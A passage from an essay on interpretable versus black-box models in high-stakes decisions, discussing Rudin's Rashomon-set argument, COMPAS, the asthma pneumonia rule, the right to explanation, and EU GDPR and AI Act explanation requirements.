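Doboszewski and Elder also point out that the social stakes in astronomy are low, since a mistaken picture of a black hole is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm. They accept that there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models for sentencing and probation. Their argument shows that people can establish a model's reliability without understanding its inner workings, but not that a court or hospital should accept reliability alone.

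The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty" limits what people can learn about the world from an opaque model more than the model's complexity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to people's understanding, because doctors have independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to the disease. A network that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such support, so people learn very little from its accuracy.

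Black hole research supports her view. Astronomers have simulated the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and compared the simulations with eleven facts from observations. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. A network trained on these simulations would inherit their faults, however well people understood the network.

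The pneumonia case also fits, because the rule about asthma was readable and still misleading. The team lacked evidence connecting the hospital's records to the risk of staying at home. Being able to read the rule allowed the doctors to notice that this evidence was missing, but did not provide it.

### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She objects on principle to explaining a black box after the fact. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

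Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS learned from data. The whole model predicts an arrest within two years if any of the following is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
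- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They also leave less room for mistakes. If people enter 1% of the answers wrongly, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

A judge also has to combine the prediction with facts that the model leaves out. Anyone who reads the three rules can see what they leave out, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is.

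However, COMPAS is a poor example of a neural network because experts designed it by hand. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complicated models. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models predicted defaults just as well.

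Rudin's explanation for such results is that a dataset often has many equally good models. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

Here L(f) is the error of a model f, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error people will accept. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

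Noise in the data makes the set larger. Whether someone will be arrested depends on many things that no record contains, so even the best model is often wrong. Suppose that two models are right about 70% of the time on 1,000 test cases. Chance alone typically shifts each measured accuracy by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so the data can't show which is better if they differ by only one point. In an interview with Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that she and her collaborators have proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

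She says she came to this view while working on New York's power grid. She first used a black box to suggest repairs, but its suggestions made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out errors in both the models and the data. Once those errors were fixed, the simple models were more accurate than the black boxes.

The Rashomon set offers a remedy for the asthma problem, too. Suppose that 5% of the pneumonia patients have asthma. Raising their predicted risk from 5% to 25% would increase the model's average error over all patients by

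(0.0875 − 0.0475) × 0.05 = 0.002

The safer model is therefore nearly as good on the hospital's records as the dangerous one, and the team could choose it by requiring that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and his colleagues made such corrections easier by using a model that adds separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. Doctors can see asthma's contribution and change it.

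But a readable model's mistakes are caught only if someone examines it and knows enough to object. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who could see the formula for pricing flats were worse at correcting its mistake about a flat with three bathrooms. Readable models are also sometimes less accurate than black boxes, as the Pittsburgh rules were compared with the networks. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered a large insurance company a neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

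### Pictures and text

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables, whose columns have meanings such as age or number of arrests. A pixel has no such meaning, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing.

Rudin and her colleagues built an image-classifying network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. If it classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, it can show that the head resembled one sparrow's head and the throat another's. It reaches its answer by adding up these similarities, with different weights, so they are part of the calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary ones on which it was based.

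It is only partly readable, though, because an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities. The viewer can see that the network treated two heads as alike, but not which features led it to do so. Seeing the match would probably expose a network that was comparing the lettering on X-rays, but might not expose one that was judging a patient's age from bone density.

The argument about noise is also weaker for images, because a clear photograph of a bird is usually enough to identify its species, while a criminal record leaves much uncertain about what a person will do. A complicated model can therefore gain more from its complexity on photographs, and Rudin supports interpretable image networks with examples rather than with the Rashomon argument.

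A list of rules can choose between "arrest" and "no arrest", but nobody has written one that can answer questions in fluent English, as a chatbot does. OpenAI's sparse language models are a step towards interpretable chatbots, but they are tiny and expensive to train. Rudin's proposed policy allows for such cases, because it would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

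### Reasons for the people affected

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts with the person whom an institution judges. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she argues that people have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to act on their own behalf when institutions make decisions about them. In outline, the argument is:

1. People need to be able to pursue and defend their interests within institutions that have power over them.
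2. Before a decision, they can do this only if they know the rules well enough to plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules, so that they can correct mistakes and challenge unfair treatment.
3. Institutions therefore owe them explanations.

People may need a decision explained even when the model that made it is usually accurate. If a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, someone in the other 5% still needs to know what to dispute. An applicant the model judged correctly may also want to know what to change before applying again.

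One objection is that explainable models can be less accurate. If an opaque model would save ten more lives per thousand patients than an explainable one, many patients would give up the explanation. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest where people can use an explanation, as with loans, jobs and welfare benefits, and weaker where a patient mainly wants to survive.

The pneumonia case suggests that even patients could benefit from knowing the reasons for a decision. A patient told they were being sent home partly because of their asthma would have good reason to ask whether that was a mistake. Patients often know things that their records leave out, or can spot errors in the records. But nobody should have to depend on patients to catch mistakes, because someone with severe pneumonia is too ill to challenge the decision.

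Under Vredenburgh's argument, a post-hoc explanation could be enough if it accurately described the rule that mattered in the person's case. Nobody would need to follow the network's arithmetic. An explanation that only sounded reasonable would be worse than none, because the person might spend months correcting something that had made no difference to the decision.

### A double standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and their colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. People accept a judge's sentence without examining the judge's neurons. The judge gives reasons in ordinary terms, such as the seriousness of the offence, and others can question those reasons. Society accepts people's accounts of their own decisions, even though experiments suggest that these accounts are often unreliable. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that machines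 should have to meet the same standard as people, by giving the same kind of reasons.

This is a good argument against requiring a full account of a network's inner workings before anyone may use it, but a less convincing one for trusting a network as much as a doctor with an equal record. A doctor who had treated only the Pittsburgh patients would still know from medical school that asthma is dangerous, and would not conclude from the asthmatic patients' recovery that they needed no treatment. The model had no information beyond the patients' records. A hospital chain that uses one model in fifty hospitals will also repeat the model's mistakes in all of them, whereas two doctors tend to make different mistakes.

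Asking for more from machines than from people also makes practical sense, because machines can provide more. A bank can rerun its model with one fact changed and see whether the answer is different, which it can't do with a loan officer.

### What European law requires

European law has taken up part of Vredenburgh's demand. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given it to her.

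The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. It held that people have to be able to tell which of their data a company used and how, so the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the computation meets this requirement. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

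A post-hoc explanation could therefore satisfy the ruling. The most promising kind is a counterfactual that the company has checked by rerunning the model, such as that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A local surrogate is less likely to be enough, because the Court asked for the principles actually applied, and a surrogate describes a simpler model that only imitates the real one. Attribution scores come from the real model, but people can easily misread them, as with the zeros for XOR.

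Even a good explanation of this kind has limits. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that the most popular explanation methods can't tell people whether the decision about them was wrong. The Austrian customer could learn how the firm had used her data and correct any errors. But she would need evidence about other customers to find out whether people like her really fail to pay their phone bills.

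Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a second right, to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern those that a machine makes alone.

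It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The amendment did not change Article 86, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk was also postponed. A company could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

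The amended Act generally exempts systems already in use before its high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. However, older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A post-hoc explanation could probably satisfy Article 86 more easily than it could satisfy the GDPR ruling. A bank can describe the system's role without looking inside it by saying, for instance, that an employee refuses any applicant with a score below 600. A list of the factors that lowered the score might count as the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not specify how faithful that list must be to the system, a gap that Rudin criticised in European rules in 2018.

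The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. If a European hospital used the pneumonia model this way, a patient with asthma who was sent home because of its prediction could ask for an explanation. A truthful explanation would reveal the mistake, but only after the patient had gone home. The doctors in Pittsburgh found the rule by reading the model before anyone relied on it.
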